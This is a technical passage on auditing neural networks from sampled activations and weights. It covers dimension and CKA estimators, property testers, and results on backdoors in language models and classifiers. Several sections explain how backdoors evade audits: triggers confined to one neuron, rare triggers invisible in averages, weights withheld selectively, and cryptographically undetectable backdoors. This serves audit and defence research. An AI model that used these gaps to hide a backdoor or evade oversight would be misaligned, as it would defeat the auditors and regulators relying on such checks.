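If two neurons always rise and fall together, they carry one pattern between them, not two. The participation ratio is an effective count of the separate patterns, or dimensions. To calculate it, one subtracts each neuron's average over the prompts and works out the covariance matrix, which records how much every pair of neurons varies together. The eigenvalues of this matrix, written *λ*, are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions. The participation ratio is

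*γ* = (sum of *λ*)² / (sum of *λ*²)

If 500 directions have equal variance and the rest have none, *γ* is 500. Weak directions add little to *γ*, so variances of 10, 10 and 1 give 21²/201, or about 2.2, instead of the 3 that a plain count would give. Researchers have linked *γ* to how easily a linear classifier can separate categories, which is what many probes do.

The naive approach is to apply the formula directly to the sampled table. Chun and colleagues show that, on average,

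1/naive estimate ≈ 1/*P* + 1/*Q* + 1/*γ*

The approximation assumes that *P*, *Q* and *γ* are all large, that the values are centred on zero, and that every prompt and every neuron has the same overall response strength. With 1,000 prompts, 100 neurons and a true value of 500, the right-hand side is 0.001 + 0.01 + 0.002 = 0.013, so the naive estimate is about 77. Running a million prompts would raise it only to 83. Measuring 1,000 neurons instead of 100 would raise it to 250, still half the true value.

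Solving this equation for *γ* is unreliable because real neurons differ in strength. A more general version of the law replaces *Q* with the smaller, effective number of strongly responding neurons. Suppose the 100 neurons are just unequal enough to count as 90. The naive estimate is then 71, and solving the simple equation would give about 320 when the true value is 500. It is better to remove the bias where it arises than to correct for it afterward with the simple equation.

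### Where the bias comes from

Both halves of the participation ratio are averages of products of table entries. For the denominator, one picks two prompts, *i* and *j*, and two neurons, *a* and *b*, and multiplies the four values where they cross:

*x*(*i*, *a*) × *x*(*j*, *a*) × *x*(*i*, *b*) × *x*(*j*, *b*)

Suppose the values are scaled so that the numerator of the ratio is 1. The average of this product over the full table is then 1/*γ*, or 0.002 if the true dimension is 500. The average is small because positive and negative products mostly cancel.

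The naive calculation also includes the cases where *a* and *b* are the same neuron. The product is then *x*(*i*, *a*)² × *x*(*j*, *a*)², which is never negative and averages about 1. These cases hardly matter in a table with millions of columns, but with 100 neurons they are one choice in 100, so they add about 0.01 to the average. Picking the same prompt twice happens once in 1,000 choices and adds another 0.001. The denominator is then 0.013 instead of 0.002, and dividing 1 by 0.013 gives 77.

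The remedy is to average only over products with two different prompts and two different neurons. Any two different neurons in the sample are a random pair from the population, so over many draws the average product equals the population's. The same reasoning applies to the numerator. Centring the data introduces products with up to four different prompts, so the method needs at least four prompts. The calculation is practical because the terms that repeat a prompt or neuron can be subtracted from the full sum.

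A slight bias remains because the ratio of two unbiased estimates is itself biased, but it is usually negligible compared with the bias removed. For a population of known size, such as a layer with 8,192 neurons, Chun and colleagues give a separate version that restores the repeated terms at their proper weight. To use it, an auditor needs to know the total number of prompts in the pool and the total number of neurons, which is usually clear from the architecture.

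### Comparing two sets of activations

An auditor who wants to know whether the model on sale matches the one that passed the tests could run the same prompts through both and compare the activations. Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, is a common score for this. Within each set of activations, one measures how similar every pair of prompts is, by multiplying their two centred lists of values neuron by neuron and adding up the results. Let *H*(*a*, *b*) be the average, over pairs of prompts, of the similarity in set *a* times the similarity in set *b*. Then

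CKA = *H*(*a*, *b*) / √(*H*(*a*, *a*) × *H*(*b*, *b*))

The CKA score is 1 if the prompts are arranged the same way in both sets, apart from overall scale, and 0 if the two sets vary independently. Rotating a full set of activations does not change the score, so CKA is suitable for the running sum, where a single coordinate has no fixed meaning.

The version of CKA in wide use corrects for having a sample of prompts but not for having a sample of neurons. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, trace the resulting bias to the same repeats. If the auditor draws the two sets of neurons separately, the numerator compares different neurons and is unbiased. But each term in the denominator compares a set with itself, so every neuron also meets itself there and the denominator is too large. The average score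 is approximately

true CKA / √((1 + (*γa* − 1)/*Qa*) × (1 + (*γb* − 1)/*Qb*))

where *γa* and *γb* are the participation ratios of the two full representations and *Qa* and *Qb* are the numbers of neurons sampled. The formula assumes that random variation in the estimates is negligible and that every neuron's variance has been scaled to the same value.

If we draw 100 neurons separately from each of two identical representations of dimension 500, each bracket is 1 + 499/100 = 5.99, so the score is about 0.17 instead of the true value of 1. An auditor could easily conclude that the developer had swapped the model. Reaching 0.9 would take about 4,500 neurons from each. If both sets contain the same 100 neurons, the numerator is inflated too and identical activations score exactly 1, but the score for models that differ somewhat is still biased.

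Chun and colleagues point out that the bias in the standard version multiplies the true score, so it disappears only when the true score is 0. Earlier researchers thought the standard version had solved the problem because it correctly scores two unrelated sets of random numbers at 0, however many neurons they contain. Chun and colleagues' version leaves out each neuron's product with itself.

### Tests on brains and on Llama 3

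Synthetic data provide the clearest test because the right answer is known. Chun and colleagues generated noisy data with 50 true dimensions, and their corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes. If we ignore the noise, the law above gives a naive estimate of about 29 for 200 prompts and 100 neurons. For CKA, they simulated two identical populations with 300 dimensions. With 200 neurons visible from each, the formula gives a standard score of 0.40. The simulations agreed with the formula, and the corrected score recovered the true value of 1.

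Nobody knows the true dimension of a brain area, so the four brain datasets allow only a test of consistency. They cover the mouse primary visual cortex, two macaque visual areas and one human visual area, recorded by three different methods. When the team discarded neurons or images at random, the corrected estimate barely changed, while the naive one fell. A stable estimate could still be wrong, but the synthetic results make that less likely.

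Chun and colleagues also used the macaque recordings for a stricter test of CKA. They compared two separate sets of electrodes in the same brain region of the same animal, for which the true score should be 1 on average. The standard score was far too low and depended on the number of electrodes, whereas the corrected score came close to 1 even with very few electrodes. An auditor can run the same check by randomly splitting a layer's visible neurons into two halves. A corrected score well below 1 would show that the sample is too small or that an assumption has failed. But a score near 1 would not reveal how the developer picked the neurons, because both halves come from the same visible set.

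There is less evidence from language models. Chun and colleagues ran 483 sentences in each of nine languages through a Llama 3 base model and recorded all 4,096 neurons of each layer's output at the last token. They subsampled the sentences but never the neurons. With a tenth of the sentences, the naive estimate was much too low, though it preserved the broad pattern across layers, and the corrected estimate showed finer detail. This supports correcting for a limited sample of prompts in a language model. The correction for neurons, which matters more to an auditor with partial access, rests on theory, simulations and data from brains. It would be easy to test on a public model by hiding most of the neurons and comparing the estimate with the known answer.

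### Unequal sampling and gaps

Electrodes tend to pick up some kinds of neuron more than others, and a developer's selection may also favor some kinds. Chun and colleagues correct for this with importance weights. A neuron's weight is its kind's share of the full population divided by its kind's share of the sample. If half of a layer's neurons are type A and half are type B, but 80% of the visible ones are type A, each type-A neuron gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each type-B neuron gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. A product that involves one neuron of each type is multiplied by both weights.

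These weights serve the same purpose as Horvitz and Thompson's and, like those, they fail if some kind of neuron in the population had no chance of appearing in the sample. The auditor also has to know the true mix of kinds in the population. In their example from the visual cortex, where neurons prefer edges at particular angles, the team assume that all preferred angles are equally common. An auditor would have to trust the developer's account of the mix or use figures from a similar public model.

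Individual cells of the table may also be missing, for example if the developer blanks out some neurons on some prompts. The estimator can skip every product that includes a missing cell and divide by the number of products left. This is valid only if the pattern of missing cells is independent of which prompts and neurons are in the sample. If the developer blanks out values because they reveal something confidential, that condition fails and the corrected estimate is biased by an unknown amount.

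### How many neurons have one main job

The share of neurons with some property is simpler to estimate, because it involves no products and so no repeats. One such estimate attracted a lot of attention in October 2026. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that single neurons mostly do not mix unrelated concepts, contrary to what many researchers had come to believe. Cammarata, of the interpretability start-up Goodfire, drew the estimate from audits of the open model Qwen3-32B. A feed-forward neuron can take positive or negative values, and the audits treated each sign as a separate "pole". Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

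Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and reports these percentages without a sample size or selection method, so how far they generalize depends on how the team chose the neurons. If the team drew 400 poles at random from the whole model, the 90% would apply to the whole model, with a margin of error of about three points either way. If it drew them from a few layers, the figure would cover only those layers, and Cammarata notes that the share varies with depth. If it picked neurons that looked promising, the usual margin of error would be meaningless, as Meng's identity shows. The share also depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as "one thing", and no sampling method can settle either question.

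*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch. It also reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings. That figure does not directly contradict the 90%, because researchers could have a good label for almost every neuron and still not know how the neurons combine to produce an answer.

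In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output. They found that it contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They counted cases rather than neurons, so a neuron that does one job on one prompt and an unrelated job on another passes this test both times, although it might fail Cammarata's. One of their example neurons, from layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adds the name "John" when a prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and also when it concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel.

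Cammarata reports similar results in other models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3. For a claim about models in general, however, each model counts as one observation, even if a million of its neurons are measured. Models with secret weights could not be selected at all. In the forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) expects at least some of the work to carry over to the leading companies' unpublished architectures, but concedes that outsiders have no way of knowing.

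A related measurement gives an idea of how much models can differ. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many alternative feed-forward blocks called experts. They found that most neurons had a single or dominant role, but some had several. When they silenced all but the strongest 7.8% of the chosen experts' neurons on each token, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

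inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, then measured what share of neurons 23 open models had to keep to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family it was 37.9% for the smallest model and 21.5% for the largest. Part of the gap comes from what each team counted. The 7.8% leaves out a shared expert that processes every token, and including it brings the figure for Goodfire's model to about 18% under the same rule. The post comes from a new forum account, and its promised test of the 90% claim had not appeared when it went up on 28 November 2026.

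### Unseen layers and rare features

The corrections recover averages over the population the auditor sampled. In the Llama 3 experiment, the number of dimensions rose towards the middle layers and then fell, so even a perfect estimate for a late layer would be too low for the middle of the network. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This helps an auditor interpret a neuron wherever it is, but not determine which neurons an unseen layer contains.

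Rare features barely change these averages, even within a layer the auditor has sampled. Suppose a layer has 500 directions of equal variance, and a backdoor adds one more that is active on one prompt in a million, at ten times the usual strength. Its variance is 100/1,000,000, or 0.0001, times that of each other direction, and it raises the participation ratio from 500 to 500.0002. CKA between the clean and the backdoored model could be almost exactly 1 on ordinary prompts. A high share of understandable neurons doesn't rule out a backdoor either. If 2–4% of the poles in Llama 3 70B were not understood, that would be roughly 90,000 to 180,000 poles.

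Choosing neurons deliberately helps when looking for something rare. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the output, and compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into the models. Neurons chosen this way cannot be used to estimate how common a feature is, and comparing every neuron requires the full weights of both versions of the model.

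## What can be proved about a network from a sample of its weights

An auditor could use sampling theory to estimate the typical size of a network's weights very precisely and still not know whether the network ever produces a forbidden output. Property testing, a branch of theoretical computer science, studies how much one can prove about such questions from a small sample.

### Property testing

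Goldreich's *Introduction to Testing Graph Properties* describes property testing as the study of very fast randomised algorithms that decide whether an object has a given property or is far from every object that has it. Such an algorithm, called a tester, looks at only a few places in the object. It may give either answer for an object that lacks the property but is close to having it.

Suppose a list of a million digits should contain only zeros. Confirming that every digit is zero takes a million readings. If the tester only has to catch lists in which at least 1% of the digits are wrong, then by the rule of three, 300 random readings give a 95% chance of finding a wrong digit. The same number would be enough for a list of a trillion digits. However, a list with only one wrong digit will almost always pass this test.

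*Property Testing of Computational Networks* (Czumaj and Sohler, 2025) applies this approach to neural networks. The tester can look up any weight, and its efficiency is measured by how many weights it looks up. The basic network has *n* binary inputs, one hidden layer of *m* neurons, and one output. A matrix *A* holds the *nm* weights from inputs to hidden neurons, and a vector *w* holds the *m* weights from hidden neurons to the output. All weights lie between −1 and 1. Each hidden neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The network outputs 1 if the final sum, *w*ᵀ ReLU(*Ax*), is positive, and 0 otherwise.

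The main property they test is whether the network outputs 0 on every input. If an output of 1 stands for a forbidden action, this is a small-scale version of the claim that a model never takes that action. The property is also related to whether two models compute the same function, because networks *f* and *g* give the same output on every input exactly when ReLU(*f* − *g*) + ReLU(*g* − *f*) is always 0.

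Czumaj and Sohler prove that deciding exactly whether a ReLU network ever outputs 1 is NP-hard, even for someone who has every weight. This means that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe have none. Their proof uses a network with only three hidden neurons. Its weights encode a list of whole numbers, and each input pattern picks out some of them. One neuron pushes the output up slightly, and the other two cancel the push unless the chosen numbers add up to exactly half the total. The network can therefore output 1 only if the list splits into two groups with equal sums, and deciding whether a list does so is a well-known hard problem. Without ReLU the question would be easy, because one could multiply the two layers together and look for a positive entry.

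Limiting the number of inputs doesn't always make a network practical to verify. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) study networks with real-valued inputs. With one hidden layer of *n* neurons and *d* inputs, brute force takes roughly *n* to the power *d* steps, which is 10²⁰ for 100 neurons and ten inputs. They prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no method does fundamentally better in the worst case.

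### A tester whose cost does not depend on network size

Czumaj and Sohler avoid this difficulty by asking the tester to catch only networks that are far from harmless. Their definition of "far" has two parameters, one for the weights and one for the inputs. A network is (*ε*, *δ*)-close to always outputting 0 if one could change at most a fraction *ε* of the weights in each layer and get a network that outputs 1 on at most a fraction *δ* of all inputs. In symbols, there must be an edited network (*A*′, *w*′) that computes a function *g* with

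- ‖*A* − *A*′‖₀ ≤ *εnm* and ‖*w* − *w*′‖₀ ≤ *εm*, where ‖·‖₀ counts the entries that differ
- Pr[*g*(*x*) = 1] ≤ *δ*, for an input *x* drawn uniformly at random.

If no such edited network exists, the original is (*ε*, *δ*)-far. For a network with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 hidden neurons, *ε* = 0.1 allows changes to 100,000 first-layer weights and 100 output weights.

Their first theorem states that a tester can distinguish networks that always output 0 from networks that are (*ε*, *δ*)-far from doing so, with a chance of error of at most *λ* in each case, by reading on the order of

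ln²(1/(*ελ*)) / *ε*⁶

weights. The theorem requires *ε* to be between 1/*m* and 1/2, *λ* to be below 1/2, and *δ* to be at least e^(−*n*/16), which is tiny for any sizable *n*. Neither *n* nor *m* appears in the formula, so the number of readings stays the same however large the network becomes.

The tester works as follows:

1. Draw *s* inputs and *t* hidden neurons at random.
2. Read every weight between the chosen inputs and the chosen neurons, and the output weight of each chosen neuron.
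3. Scale up the small network's output by *nm*/(*st*) to make up for the missing parts, and subtract a safety margin of *εnm*/16.
4. Try every on/off pattern of the chosen inputs. Reject the network if any pattern gives a positive result, and otherwise accept it.

On any network of realistic size, the tester would have to read everything, because the constant factor in the number of readings is enormous. Without that constant, the formula gives 28 million readings at *ε* = 0.1 and a 5% chance of error, since 1/*ε*⁶ is one million and the logarithmic factor is about 28. That would be a tiny sample of a network with a trillion weights. The published tester, however, draws *s* = 2²⁰ ln(1/(*ελ*))/*ε*² inputs and *t* = 2³⁰ ln(1/(*ελ*))/*ε*⁴ hidden neurons, which comes to about 560 million inputs, 57 trillion neurons and 3 × 10²² readings. Czumaj and Sohler did not try to make the constants small,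 but even the smallest samples that satisfy the conditions in their proof would need about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ readings, some 20 million times the number of weights in Llama 3 70B.

The amount of computation is a separate problem, because trying every pattern of *s* inputs takes 2*ˢ* trials. The theorem therefore describes how the work required grows, and does not give auditors a procedure they could use now.

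### Why a random block of weights is enough

The proof first shows that a network far from harmless must misbehave strongly on at least one input, meaning that its final sum exceeds *εnm*/8. Suppose the sum never exceeded this threshold. One could then choose a fraction *ε* of the hidden neurons, all with positive output weights, and set their output weights to −1 and their incoming weights to 1. (If there are too few such neurons, setting their output weights to zero makes the network harmless.) Each edited neuron subtracts the number of active entries in the input from the final sum. Nearly every random input has more than *n*/4 active entries, so the edits lower the sum by at least *εnm*/8, and the network outputs 0 on nearly all inputs. The original network would therefore be close to harmless, which contradicts the assumption.

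A far network therefore has some bad input on which the sum exceeds *εnm*/8. With 1,000 inputs, 1,000 hidden neurons and *ε* = 0.1, that is 12,500 out of a maximum of one million. For any fixed input, the scaled-up result from the randomly sampled small network differs from the true sum by at most *εnm*/16, except with probability *λ*. When this bound holds for the bad input, the small network's result exceeds the safety margin and the tester rejects.

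The tester must also accept networks that really are harmless, which requires it to be right about all 2*ˢ* patterns at once. Each pattern on the chosen inputs, with every other input switched off, is also a valid input to the full network, so the full network's sum on it is zero or negative. Only the sampling of hidden neurons can introduce an error. Czumaj and Sohler make the chance of a serious error on each pattern smaller than *λ*/2*ˢ*, so the chance of a serious error on at least one pattern is at most *λ*. This is why the tester needs many more hidden neurons than inputs.

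The proof depends on the random draw in the first step. If a developer picks the neurons, the small network may not resemble the large one. The tester also needs complete blocks of weights. The same number of weights scattered over the matrix would seldom include two that share a neuron, so they would reveal little about how a neuron combines its inputs.

### Completing a network from a few known weights

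Because it relies on sampling, the tester will sometimes reject a harmless network. A regulator might want a tester that never does. Czumaj and Sohler give one that reads all the connections from a random sample of inputs and rejects only when it has found an input that makes the network output 1. The number of weights it reads is on the order of *m* ln(*m*/*λ*)/*ε*², which grows with the width of the hidden layer.

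They also prove that any tester meeting this standard must read a number of weights proportional to *m*. Suppose an auditor has read at most *m*/4 weights, chosen in any way. Someone could then fill in the rest so that the network always outputs 0. They would first set every unread output weight to −1. They would then set each unread first-layer weight to 1 if it leads to a neuron with a negative or zero output weight, and to −1 if it leads to one with a positive output weight. Each active input would push the final sum down by at least *m*/2, while the weights the auditor has read could push it back up by at most *m*/4. Since those weights are consistent with a harmless network, the auditor can never use them to reject a network with certainty.

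If fewer than *m*/4 weights are known, one can fill in the rest in a similar way so that the network outputs 1 on every input except the one with all entries off. The same few weights are therefore compatible with a network that never misbehaves and one that nearly always does. This resembles Manski's worst-case bounds when nearly everything is missing, except that here the auditor wants to learn what the network does, not what share of its parts are clean.

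The argument applies only to very small samples. In a toy network with the dimensions of one Llama 3 70B feed-forward matrix (8,192 inputs and 28,672 neurons), *m*/4 is 7,168 weights, or 0.003% of the total. But for a worst-case guarantee, the position of the missing weights can matter much more than their number, so a developer who chooses what to withhold can create the same uncertainty while showing almost everything. If the auditor of this network sees all of *A* and none of *w*, only 0.012% of the weights are missing. Yet the network always outputs 0 if those weights are all −1, and outputs 1 whenever any hidden neuron is active if they are all 1.

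The more efficient tester avoids the completion argument by accepting a small risk of error. A harmless completion always exists, but if the network is far from harmless, a random block will usually look so bad that it would rarely come from a harmless network. As with the 60 clean layers in the earlier example, we can draw a stronger conclusion because we know the selection was random.

### Unknown inputs and random inputs

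The first theorem measures misbehaviour over uniformly random inputs. People do not send a model random inputs, and an auditor may not know what they will send. Czumaj and Sohler therefore also consider a tester that can draw examples from the input distribution and must work for any such distribution. They prove that, for every constant *k* greater than 1, this tester must make at least on the order of *n*^(1 − 1/*k*) queries, which approaches *n* as *k* grows. For a network with a million inputs, ignoring constants, the bound is 1,000 queries for *k* = 2 and about 250,000 for *k* = 10.

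In the simplest version of the proof, the inputs form secret pairs, and every example has exactly one pair switched on. In one family of networks, the pairing has no effect on the weights, and the network always outputs 0. In the other, both members of a pair have identical weights into the neurons that push the output up, so switching on a pair makes the network output 1. The two families look the same until the tester examines both members of a pair, which takes about √*n* attempts, for the same reason that a fairly small group of people probably includes two with the same birthday. Groups larger than pairs are even harder to find. An auditor of a real model could face a similar problem if the harmful behaviour depends on a combination of features that is common in use but that nobody has pointed out.

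Czumaj and Sohler also give an example in which reading weights works far better than trying random inputs. One block of inputs pushes the output up, and a second block, twice as large, pushes it down. The network outputs 1 only when the first block has more than twice as many active inputs as the second. With 100,000 inputs and blocks of 3,800 and 7,600, the probability that a random input makes the network output 1 is below 1 in 10²⁰⁶. No realistic number of random tests would find such an input, and the number needed grows exponentially with the size of the network. The weight-reading tester rejects the network after reading a number of weights that does not grow with the network's size.

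The example rules out black-box testing that relies on uniformly random inputs, but not black-box testing in general. Switching on a single input from the first block, and nothing else, gives an output of 1, so trying the 100,000 inputs one at a time would expose the network without any access to its weights. The weight-reading tester has an advantage only on extremely large networks, because the proof requires *ε* below 2⁻¹⁶, where 1/*ε*⁶ is more than 10²⁸. For a network with 100,000 inputs, it would be simpler to read all ten billion weights.

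### Small changes count as close

The most important limitation for an auditor is that the tester may accept a network that is a few edits away from a harmless one, because such a network doesn't count as "far". An attacker who plants a backdoor in a harmless model by changing a few weights creates such a network.

Suppose an attacker rewires one hidden neuron in a harmless network with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 hidden neurons, so that the neuron responds to a trigger. This changes at most 1,000 of the million first-layer weights and one of the 1,000 output weights, or 0.1% of each layer, and can raise the final sum by at most 2,000. At *ε* = 0.1 the tester's safety margin is 6,250, so it would accept this network even if its sample included every weight. Choosing a smaller *ε* doesn't solve the problem. The theorem requires *ε* to be greater than 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of hidden neurons,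 and rewiring one neuron changes at most a fraction 1/*m* of each layer. A network with a backdoor confined to one neuron therefore always counts as close to the harmless original.

The second parameter, *δ*, creates another gap, because a network whose trigger appears in less than a fraction *δ* of inputs is close to harmless without any edits. The theorem allows *δ* to be extremely small, so this gap matters less than the first.

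Another of Czumaj and Sohler's theorems shows how loose this notion of closeness is. If *ε* is at least as large as both 1/*m* and 2√(ln(2/*δ*)/*n*), every network of this type is close either to always outputting 0 or to outputting 1 on everything except the all-off input. For *ε* = 0.1 and *δ* = 1%, this applies to any network with about 2,120 or more inputs and at least ten hidden neurons. Changing a tenth of the weights in any such network can make it give the same answer on 99% of inputs. The test can still be informative, because many networks are close to only one of the two. But "close to harmless" is a much weaker statement than it sounds, and an auditor who reported it to a regulator would need to explain that.

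### Backdoors that all the weights do not reveal

An auditor who has every weight of a network may still be unable to find a backdoor in it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for some networks, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. In the paper, a company trains a classifier for a client and plants a backdoor that lets the company change the classifier's answer on any input by altering that input slightly. Even if the client has all the weights and the training data, no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" here means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size.

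The theorem covers two training methods, both based on random features. For one, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case. For the other, it assumes that it is hard to find a group of fully connected points hidden in a random graph. Nobody has proved either assumption. These constructions have at most one hidden layer. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) has since shown that in some deeper networks the honest and backdoored versions are so statistically similar that nobody could reliably tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power.

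Unlike in the completion argument, where the auditor lacked information and reading more weights would help, the auditor here has all the weights and still cannot extract the answer. Full access therefore doesn't guarantee that an auditor could certify that a model has no backdoors. However, the theorem applies to backdoors designed to be hidden, and does not imply that a clumsily planted one is hard to find.

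Later work has concentrated on defences that do not require finding the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues had already suggested several. Their white-box backdoors depend on control over the random numbers used in training, so a client could supply those numbers or demand proof that the company drew them honestly. Inspecting the finished weights cannot replace this evidence from the training process. Goldwasser and colleagues caution that such proofs take much more computing than the training itself, and that the approach works better when the company only provides computing power than when it also designs the training.

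A follow-up, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), shows that one can sometimes provably weaken or remove a backdoor without detecting it, using only the model's inputs and outputs. Whether this works depends on the structure of the correct answers in the task, which an attacker cannot choose. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) analyses attacks that must work for a randomly chosen trigger. If computing power is unlimited, defending against them is exactly as hard as learning the functions themselves. With limited computing power, defence is strictly easier than learning, but it becomes impossible when the class of functions is rich enough to contain obfuscated programs, which run normally but whose workings nobody can understand.

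The most reassuring reply is *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), which considers an attacker who can affect a model only through the labels on poisoned training examples. The paper proves that a defender with all the weights, and with as many labelled examples of triggers and non-triggers as the attacker used, can reconstruct the rule that decides what counts as a trigger. Training that teaches the rule to the model is itself a method for learning the rule, so the defender can run the same training. An attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's and defender's success rose together when the rule was learnable and stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

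Kaneko's result is useful to a developer worried that outsiders have poisoned its training data. It is much less useful to an auditor who does not trust the developer, because the developer can also set the weights and random numbers directly. The defender also needs labelled examples of the trigger, which an auditor who doesn't yet know whether a backdoor exists will not have. Kaneko notes that reconstructing a trigger rule is a different task from detecting whether a backdoor exists.

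### How far these networks are from language models

Czumaj and Sohler extend their tester to several outputs and several hidden layers, but the sample it needs grows steeply with the number of layers. For one output and a fixed number *ℓ* of hidden layers, the sample size grows as 1/*ε*^(8*ℓ*), ignoring logarithmic factors. At *ε* = 0.1, this factor is 10¹⁶ for two hidden layers and would be 10⁶⁴⁰ for 80. The theorem also applies only to very wide networks. With two hidden layers, *ε* = 0.1 and *δ* = 1%, every layer would need more than 12 billion neurons, over 400,000 times as many as a feed-forward layer in Llama 3 70B.

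The architecture is different too, since these networks have no attention and no running sum. Uniformly random inputs make little sense for a language model, because nearly all random token sequences are gibberish. Counting edits is also a poor measure of change in such models. Fine-tuning may shift almost every weight by a tiny amount, which would count as almost a complete rewrite, while a drastic change to a single weight would count as one edit.

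The worst case for transformers is, if anything, harder. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies an idealised transformer that accepts or rejects a text, in which each attention step picks out exactly one position. The paper proves that deciding from the full weights whether such a transformer accepts any text, the counterpart of deciding whether a network always outputs 0, is EXPSPACE-complete. Under standard assumptions, this means that the time needed can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the transformer. One reason is that the shortest accepted text may be doubly exponentially long, which does not apply to real models because they have a maximum prompt length. The result also concerns only the worst case, so it does not show that any particular trained model is hard to analyse.

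The tested property also differs from what auditors want to know. The tester guarantees acceptance only for a network that outputs 0 on every input. Even if the rest of the theory applied to language models, this guarantee would not cover a model that refuses 99.9% of harmful requests, and no current model refuses all of them. Tolerant testers reliably accept nearly good objects and reject bad ones, and Czumaj and Sohler list tolerant testing of networks as an open question.

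## Experiments that judge a network from some of its weights

The proofs about sampled weights must hold for every possible network, including one whose unseen weights an adversary chose. Networks produced by ordinary training are far more regular. Some researchers have trained thousands of small networks to measure how much a fraction of the weights reveals, and others have read or deleted selected weights in real language models. A few hundred weights can be enough to predict how accurate a small network is. But in some language models, setting two weights out of more than a billion to zero ruins the model, and a random sample would probably miss both.

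### Predicting how a network was trained

Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying the classifier*, trained about 16,000 small image classifiers. They randomly chose each classifier's training images, starting values, optimizer (the rule that adjusts the weights) and other settings. They then trained other networks, called meta-classifiers, to work out those settings from the weights alone. Some meta-classifiers received all of a classifier's weights, while others received only 5,000 consecutive weights from a random position, about 5% of an average network.

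Meta-classifiers given all 92,868 weights of networks with a fixed design predicted five out of six settings fairly accurately, but not batch size, the number of images that training processes at a time. Meta-classifiers given only 5,000 weights compared well with these, partly because they had more networks to learn from. Eilertsen and colleagues also tried blocks of 100 to 20,000 weights and found that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the block's size, so going from 5,000 weights to 10,000 helped about as much as going from 100 to 200. For properties like these, an auditor therefore gains little from access to a slightly larger share of the weights.

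Some settings left traces in almost every part of the network. The method for choosing starting values was among the easiest to recognise from a small block, even though training had changed the weights. Larger blocks helped more with recognising the activation function, the nonlinear step inside each neuron. The training images left clearer traces in the convolutional layers, which come first and pick out visual features, than in the fully connected layers after them. A meta-classifier given only fully connected layers could still partly predict the size of the filters in the convolutional layers, so an auditor can sometimes learn how a developer set up a layer without seeing it.

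A simpler classifier that received only summary statistics of a block, such as its mean and percentiles, was usually much less accurate. Much of the information was therefore in how neighbouring weights relate to each other, so 5,000 weights scattered over the network would probably be less informative than a block of the same size.

Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, tried to predict how well a network performs. They trained about 120,000 networks of a single design, with four layers and 4,970 weights, on four sets of images. They scored predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing the average every time. For networks trained on greyscale photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes, the best general-purpose predictor scored as follows:

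| What the predictor received | How many numbers | R² |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 4,970 | 0.970 |
| First layer | 160 | 0.959 |
| Second layer | 2,320 | 0.926 |
| Third layer | 2,320 | 0.928 |
| Last layer | 170 | 0.969 |
| Summary statistics of all weights together | 7 | 0.914 |
| Summary statistics of each layer, with biases separate | 56 | 0.984 |

The choice of layer mattered more than the number of weights. The 170 weights of the last layer were almost as informative as the whole network, and the 160 weights of the first layer were more informative than the 2,320 of either middle layer. The 56 summary statistics were the most informative. A developer could therefore let an auditor make this prediction without releasing any individual weight, as long as the statistics came from the real model.

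These scores make the task look harder than it was. Many of the networks had learned nothing and were right about 10% of the time, so a predictor could score well largely by telling the failures from the rest. Among CIFAR-10 networks trained with two common optimizers, Adam and RMSProp, a single number was enough to separate a large group of failures perfectly: the largest bias in the last layer. (A bias is a constant that a neuron adds to its weighted inputs.)

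Predictors did worse on unfamiliar networks. When Unterthiner and colleagues trained a predictor on networks for one set of images and tested it on networks for another, it correctly picked the more accurate of two networks about 80–90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For much larger networks of a different design, the figure was 64–80%.

Neither method carries over easily to large language models. Both learn from thousands of networks for which the answer is known, and nobody can train 10,000 frontier models to calibrate a test. Making many fine-tuned versions of one model takes much less compute, and recent backdoor detectors use this approach.

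### Finding backdoors from a few tensors

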